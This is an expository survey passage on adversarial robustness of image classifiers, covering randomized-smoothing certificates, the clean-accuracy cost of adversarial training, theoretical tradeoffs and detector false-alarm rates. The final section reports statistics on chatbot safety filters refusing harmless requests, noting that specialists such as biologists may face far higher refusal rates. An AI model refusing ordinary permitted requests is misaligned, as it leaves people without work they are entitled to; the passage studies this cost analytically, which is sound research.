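Unlike an attack, a certificate gives a lower estimate of robust accuracy, because it proves that no change within a stated distance can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for a classifier of any size. They take a classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that answers with the most common vote over noisy copies of the input:

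$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the top category gets a share of at least $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. For $p = 0.9$ it is about 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is about 0.64.

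The proof works because moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the old and new clouds overlap. The attacker does best if the decision boundary of $f$ is flat and at right angles to the movement. Even then, the top category keeps a share of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, the leading class keeps at least 75% of the votes after a change of length 0.3, and its share can't fall to 50% until the change reaches length 0.64. No attack can break this guarantee, and masked gradients don't affect it, because the proof doesn't involve searching for an attack.

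Nobody can compute the exact shares for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, that bound is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. A larger guarantee therefore requires more noise, and noise makes images harder to classify. With $\sigma = 0.5$, each colour value typically moves by half its full range. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, trained on noisy images:

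| $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |

A ResNet-50 with standard training scores about 76%, so even the smallest amount of noise here lowers clean accuracy by about 9 points, and the largest lowers it by 32.

Better classifiers for noisy images have since improved these figures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image before classifying it with an ordinary classifier, and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. This is almost the same procedure as DiffPure, but taking a vote over many noisy copies makes it possible to prove robustness.

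Certificates for the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget lag much further behind. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that was trained to make proofs easier, using a method other than smoothing. At 8/255, its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a certified accuracy of about 40% with a special network design. The leading adversarially trained network scores 73.71% under attack, without a proof.

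### What a certificate doesn't cover

A smoothing certificate applies only to changes within its radius, which is often small in practice. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to about 2.9/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 0.4/255 in an ImageNet image, which has far more values. Guaranteeing resistance to changes of up to 8/255 per value in an ImageNet image would require a radius of about 12. Rotating an image or covering part of a logo usually changes it by much more than that.

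The certificate also guarantees only that small changes to the image won't alter the answer, even if that answer is wrong. If $g$ confidently calls a benign mole cancerous because of ink on the skin, that mistake can be certified too. Test results count only correct answers as certified, but in use nobody knows the right label, so certified mistakes can't be filtered out this way. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the classifier will do on images from a new scanner. Because it relies on random samples, each certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, even after 100,000 runs of the network on a single image.

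## What robustness costs on ordinary inputs

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but they seldom report the clean accuracy of the same network after standard training. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy by several points, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss better training could remove.

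### Comparing robust networks with ordinary ones

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards with networks trained in the standard way. One reference point is the best result on Papers with Code, a website that collected published test scores. Another is the published accuracy of a standard network of the same design, or of a similar design where no such figure existed. The last three columns show how many percentage points lower the robust networks score on average.

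| Images and budget | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind the same or a similar design | Behind the same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
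| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In the first row, the typical matching ordinary network gets 4% of clean images wrong, while the average robust network gets 12.5% wrong. (One of the paper's figure captions puts every robust CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy at 64% or lower, which its own tables contradict.)

Bunzel counts only two networks that beat their matched reference, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_2$ budget and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The paper also mentions a third, which is 0.17 points ahead on CIFAR-10. But when compared only with references of exactly the same design, every robust network on that leaderboard is at least 0.84 points behind. The ImageNet exception does have an exact match, but that reference may come from an older training recipe, because Bunzel chose the original published weights for such designs over improved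 ones. Better training in general could therefore explain the 0.39-point lead.

The gaps to the best ordinary networks overstate how much robustness reduces accuracy, because those networks were often trained on far more data. Bunzel tried to exclude such networks in a separate comparison, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.0%. That score belongs to CoCa, which was trained on billions of images outside ImageNet, so it was evidently not excluded.

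Matching by design is fairer, but 94 of the 184 matches use a similar design instead of the same one. For WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel also seems to have used this CIFAR-10 score in the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake. One WideResNet-70-16 there has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which add up to 95.34%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. At least six of the 38 networks in that comparison are WideResNet-70-16s. If all six were compared with 95.34%, using 80.75% instead would reduce the mean gap from 17.5 points to about 15.

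Even when the robust and ordinary networks have the same design, the accuracy gap between them depends on how well the ordinary one was trained. Bunzel's reference for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%, whereas the ordinary network of that design on RobustBench scores 94.78%. The choice of reference alone changes the gap by 1.2 points.

### Why the leaderboard gap looks so small

The leading robust network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network at the bottom of the table. The comparison favors the robust network, a WideResNet-94-16 with nearly ten times as many weights as the ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Its developers also trained it on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The extra weights and data could also have raised the ordinary network's accuracy.

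The gap is larger for robust networks with the smaller design. One trained on 20 million synthetic images has 67.31% robust accuracy and 92.44% clean accuracy, which is 2.3 points below the ordinary network's clean accuracy. An earlier one, trained with extra photographs, has 89.69% clean accuracy, 5.1 points below the ordinary network's.

### What each budget costs

The cleanest way to measure how much accuracy is lost on ordinary inputs is to train the same architecture with the same recipe and change only the perturbation budget. Hou and Liu (2026) did this in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, using ResNet-18 on three image collections, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. They attacked the models with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, so stronger attacks would probably lower the reported robust accuracy.

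| Training budget | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack at 1/255 | CIFAR-10, attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 57.86% | 0.00% | 75.42% | 60.40% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 20.50% | 69.83% | 60.23% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 28.68% | 66.11% | 58.17% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 36.57% | 61.08% | 55.44% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 43.10% | 55.62% | 51.50% |

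Training a classifier to resist very small changes reduces its clean accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy against attacks of that size by 29 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, it barely lowers clean accuracy. Training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, and the resulting CIFAR-10 network is less accurate against attacks at 1/255 than the one trained at 1/255. Training for much stronger attacks than a classifier will face therefore lowers its accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

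Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. If a share $a$ of all inputs are attacked at 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained at that budget makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only if

$$43.10\,a > (95.09 - 84.07)(1-a),$$

which means that attacks must make up more than about 20% of inputs. This counts every error as equally bad. Where one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the break-even share falls to about 0.3%.

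Larger networks seem to lose somewhat less clean accuracy. Training a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.37% to 86.40%, a drop of about 9 points, compared with 11 for a smaller network.

### A case where the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no training method can make a classifier robust without lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

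Suppose the strong feature is right 90% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$. Each weak feature alone is barely better than a coin toss. But their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves that average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The classifier that uses the average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, and a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 90% accuracy with or without the attack.

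Tsipras and colleagues proved that this applies to every classifier, not just to these two. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ and the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the right-hand side is $9\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 9% robust accuracy, and one with 95% clean accuracy can have at most 45%. At 90% clean accuracy the limit is 90%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

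The proof works because the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. To exceed 90% accuracy on clean inputs, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. But an attack on an input whose strong feature is right produces the same disagreement, and the classifier can't distinguish the two cases. The more often it follows the weak features, the more often the attack succeeds. More training data wouldn't help, since the limit applies even to a classifier computed from the exact probabilities.

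Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label. Standard training on just the strongly related pixels produced a more robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. So the mechanism occurs in real data, at least for simple classifiers. It is less clear how much of the accuracy loss for deep networks on photographs comes from it.

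### Whether photographs allow both

In the task above, the two categories overlap, and an attacker can turn typical inputs of one into typical inputs of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that photographs are different. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different categories differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual budget is about 0.031, so the two images would still be far apart if an attacker moved each towards the other by the full budget. After the researchers removed a few duplicated or very noisy images, the same held for handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and a subset of ImageNet.

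They also proved that if every pair of possible inputs from different categories is at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that resists every change smaller than $r$. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each category and picks the closest category. An input that has moved by less than $r$ is still within $r$ of its own category and more than $r$ from all others.

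That classifier requires access to every possible image in each category, including images nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that because they measured only samples, their result doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. They expect any closer pairs to be too rare to appear in the test sets.

But the distances between samples can't show on their own that a good robust classifier exists for photographs, because in high dimension random noise is enough to keep samples far apart. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, two inputs from different categories would almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, which is about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. The data would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, although no classifier for that task can be both very accurate and robust.

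Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that people are both accurate and robust to perturbations of the sizes researchers usually allow, which suggests that robustness need not reduce accuracy. But Tsipras and colleagues note that networks beat people on some standard tests, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a network that stopped using those patterns would lose some accuracy but might still match people.

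Some photographs are also ambiguous before or after a permitted change. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that uncertainty about the right label near an input limits the robust accuracy that can be proven for any classifier. The Bayes error is the error that remains even for the best possible classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters misread some CIFAR-10 images altered within 8/255, so perfect robust accuracy at that budget is probably impossible. These findings don't establish how much clean accuracy a robust classifier has to lose.

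Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that at least part of the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs is due to current training methods and could be recovered. Networks trained with the most robust methods generalised poorly, doing much better on their training images than on test images. When the researchers added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, this gap narrowed and both clean and robust test accuracy improved. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

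### How correct examples can make predictions worse

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs to a shortage of data. Adversarial training in effect adds altered images with correct labels. They show that adding correct examples can make a classifier less accurate, even when the model is linear and the data contain no errors.

Suppose a model must predict a weighted sum of three inputs, with true weights $(1, 0, 1)$. Its only training example has inputs $(0,0,1)$ and the correct value, 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, $(0,0,1)$. If we add a second correct example, with inputs $(1,1,0)$ and value 1, the smallest weights that fit both are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The added example brings the first weight closer to its true value of 1, but it also changes the second weight from 0, which was correct, to 0.5.

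If the second input varies much more than the first, this does more harm than good. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10. The average squared error was $1 \times 1^2 = 1$ before the new example. Afterwards it is

$$1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75.$$

A third example, such as $(1,0,0)$ with a value of 1, would determine all three weights and remove the error. The harm came from having too few examples to do this and from a preference for small weights that didn't suit the data.

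This explanation implies that adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy less as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, most clearly on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few images but began to reduce it with more. The two groups used different perturbation budgets and distance measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, and neither result shows what would happen with unlimited data.

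Extra training images do not need labels. In robust self-training, developers train an ordinary classifier, use it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then train a robust classifier on both these and the original labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in their linear setting, this method gives the best possible robustness without making ordinary predictions worse. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the method removed most of the added error on ordinary inputs in a small artificial problem of fitting a curve to a staircase shape.

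On CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training at every training set size, with the largest gains for small sets. This doesn't show that it is as accurate as standard training. The WideResNet-28-10 from this line of work trails the standard one by 5.1 points. The later one trained on synthetic images trails by only 2.3 points, which fits the view that a shortage of data causes much of the loss of clean accuracy.

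### Changing what counts as robust

Another proposal is to redefine robustness. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that a model that output the true probability of every label would not be optimal under the usual robust loss, because that loss applies the original image's label to every image within the perturbation budget, even where the true probabilities change.

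Suppose 90% of people would call a picture a cat, but only 50% would say the same of an altered version within the budget. A model that reports 90% for the original and 50% for the altered version is right both times, but the usual loss penalises it for becoming less sure. Pang and colleagues instead compare the model's output at each altered input with the true probabilities at that input, so a model that reports those probabilities has the lowest possible loss.

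Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so training has to rely on approximations. This training yields small gains on RobustBench over networks of the same design that also trained on a million synthetic CIFAR-10 images.

| Design | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Earlier method (2021) | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Pang and colleagues | 88.61% | 61.04% |
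| WideResNet-70-16 | Earlier method (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Pang and colleagues | 89.01% | 63.35% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improved for the smaller network. For the larger one, clean accuracy rose by half a point and robust accuracy fell by almost a point. Even the better of the two is nearly 6 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The mismatch in the definition seems to account for only a small part of the lost accuracy, perhaps because most images within the budget still have a clear label.

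### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

Developers can also keep an accurate ordinary network and combine it with a robust one. In the simplest version, the mixture's probability for category $c$ is

$$p(c\mid x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(c\mid x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(c\mid x).$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$. On a clean image of a cat, the robust network gives 50% to "dog" and 40% to "cat", while the ordinary network gives 99% to "cat". The mixture gives "cat" about 64% and classifies the image correctly. On an attacked image, the ordinary network may give 100% to a wrong category. The mixture is still right if the robust network puts the correct category ahead of every other by more than $0.4/0.6$, or about 67 percentage points.

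The method therefore works best when the robust network's confidence is high on correct predictions and low on wrong ones. Robust networks are often only 60% to 70% confident even when they are right, so this gap is usually too small. A method called MixedNUTS widens it by reshaping the robust network's scores before mixing.

On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS with 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Two robust networks with similar designs and the same amount of synthetic data have about 93.3% clean accuracy and between 70.7% and 71.1% robust accuracy. Mixing removes more than a quarter of the clean errors but lowers robust accuracy by about 1 point. The benefit is larger on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists the leading robust network with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, and MixedNUTS with 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Another mixture on CIFAR-100 has 85.21%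 clean accuracy but only 38.72% robust accuracy.

This is the best result so far for anyone who needs both kinds of accuracy, but it has drawbacks. The system has to run two large networks for each image. RobustBench also lists the mixtures as using extra training data, so some of the gain may come from an ordinary network trained on more images. The developers of MixedNUTS measured its robust accuracy with their own adaptive version of AutoAttack. Combined models have often done poorly against later attacks, so that figure is less certain than the one for a single adversarially trained network.

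### Methods from 2026

Hou and Liu trained a single network that takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features accordingly. According to the abstract, it matches or surpasses a set of networks trained for separate budgets. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% against attacks at 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for ordinary adversarial training.

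But no single setting gives both numbers. To get 93.85%, the user has to configure the network for no attack, and accuracy at 8/255 is then only 11.68%. When the user sets the budget to 8/255, robust accuracy is 45.16% and clean accuracy is 87.44%, which is still an improvement of 3.4 points on clean images and 2.1 under attack. In practice, the user won't normally know the attacker's budget, and Hou and Liu leave that case to future work. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28-10, the method's accuracy at 8/255 was only 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for a network trained at that budget.

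In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for training images on which adversarial training reduces clean accuracy but adds little robustness. They selected images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the strength of the attack on these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly changed the network's final robustness. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

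Their method therefore attacks the borderline images less strongly. It also adds a term that encourages the network's answers to change smoothly between altered images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for ordinary adversarial training. With a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. These are averages of three runs, and the gains in robust accuracy are larger than the variation between runs, so the method probably helps. However, it recovers only a small part of the 11-point loss that Hou and Liu measured for ResNet-18.

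### When adversarial training helps on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training sometimes improves performance on ordinary inputs. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a network on only a few images of handwritten digits, using altered versions of the images helped it generalise, much as rotated or cropped copies do. The benefit was weaker for photographs and disappeared as the training set grew.

Adversarial training can also make a network a better starting point for new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, retrained ImageNet networks to classify other collections of images. The robust networks were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet itself but often more accurate on the new tasks, evidently because the patterns they had learned were more useful there.

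In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie and colleagues (2020) used attacked images to raise accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Their networks kept separate internal statistics for clean and attacked images, and a large network gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy. They aimed for clean accuracy, so the result doesn't show that a network can gain that much and also resist strong attacks.

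Text classifiers can also become more robust with very little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Hou and Liu trained a news article classifier against attacks that replace words with similar ones. When the training attacks were of moderate strength, clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.2% after standard training. This difference is probably noise, but there was no sign of the large losses seen on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attacks of the same strength rose modestly, from 40.0% to 45.9%.

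### False alarms in a working detector

A more robust detector does worse on ordinary inputs largely because it raises more false alarms. Lowering the decision threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones. When harmful inputs are rare, even a small increase in the false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are harmful. The operator can choose between two settings:

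| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful inputs caught | 95% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harmful inputs caught | 95 | 99 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The looser threshold catches 4 more harmful inputs and raises about 15,000 more false alarms, or 3,750 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if missing a harmful input is at least 3,750 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true if the input could lead to mass casualties and a false alarm means a few seconds of extra checking, but it is very unlikely for spam. If 10,000 of the million inputs were harmful, the same change would catch 400 more and raise about 37 more false alarms for each extra catch.

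Operators can reduce the number of false alarms by checking in two stages. A detector that needs little computation applies the looser threshold and flags about 20,100 inputs, and a more thorough detector checks only those. If the second detector flags 98% of the harmful inputs it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, the system catches 97 harmful inputs and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The second detector checks only 2% of the traffic, so even if it needs ten times as much computation per input as the first, it adds only 20% to the computation used for detection. The estimate assumes that nobody is trying to fool both detectors at once.

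AI developers face the same choice with the filters that screen chatbot conversations for dangerous misuse. A false alarm often means that the chatbot refuses a harmless request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that filters built at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, raised the share of requests refused in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

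A later version has much smaller drawbacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. The system starts with a check that uses little computation and passes only suspicious conversations to one that uses more. It needed 40 times less computation than a single filter that reads every exchange in full.

The developer made these measurements itself, and the refusal rate for some users can be much higher than the average over all traffic. Most people never ask a chatbot about dangerous pathogens or toxic chemicals, but biologists and chemists may do so every day. If only 1 request in 100 were about these subjects and all the refusals fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the chatbot refused 5% of them.
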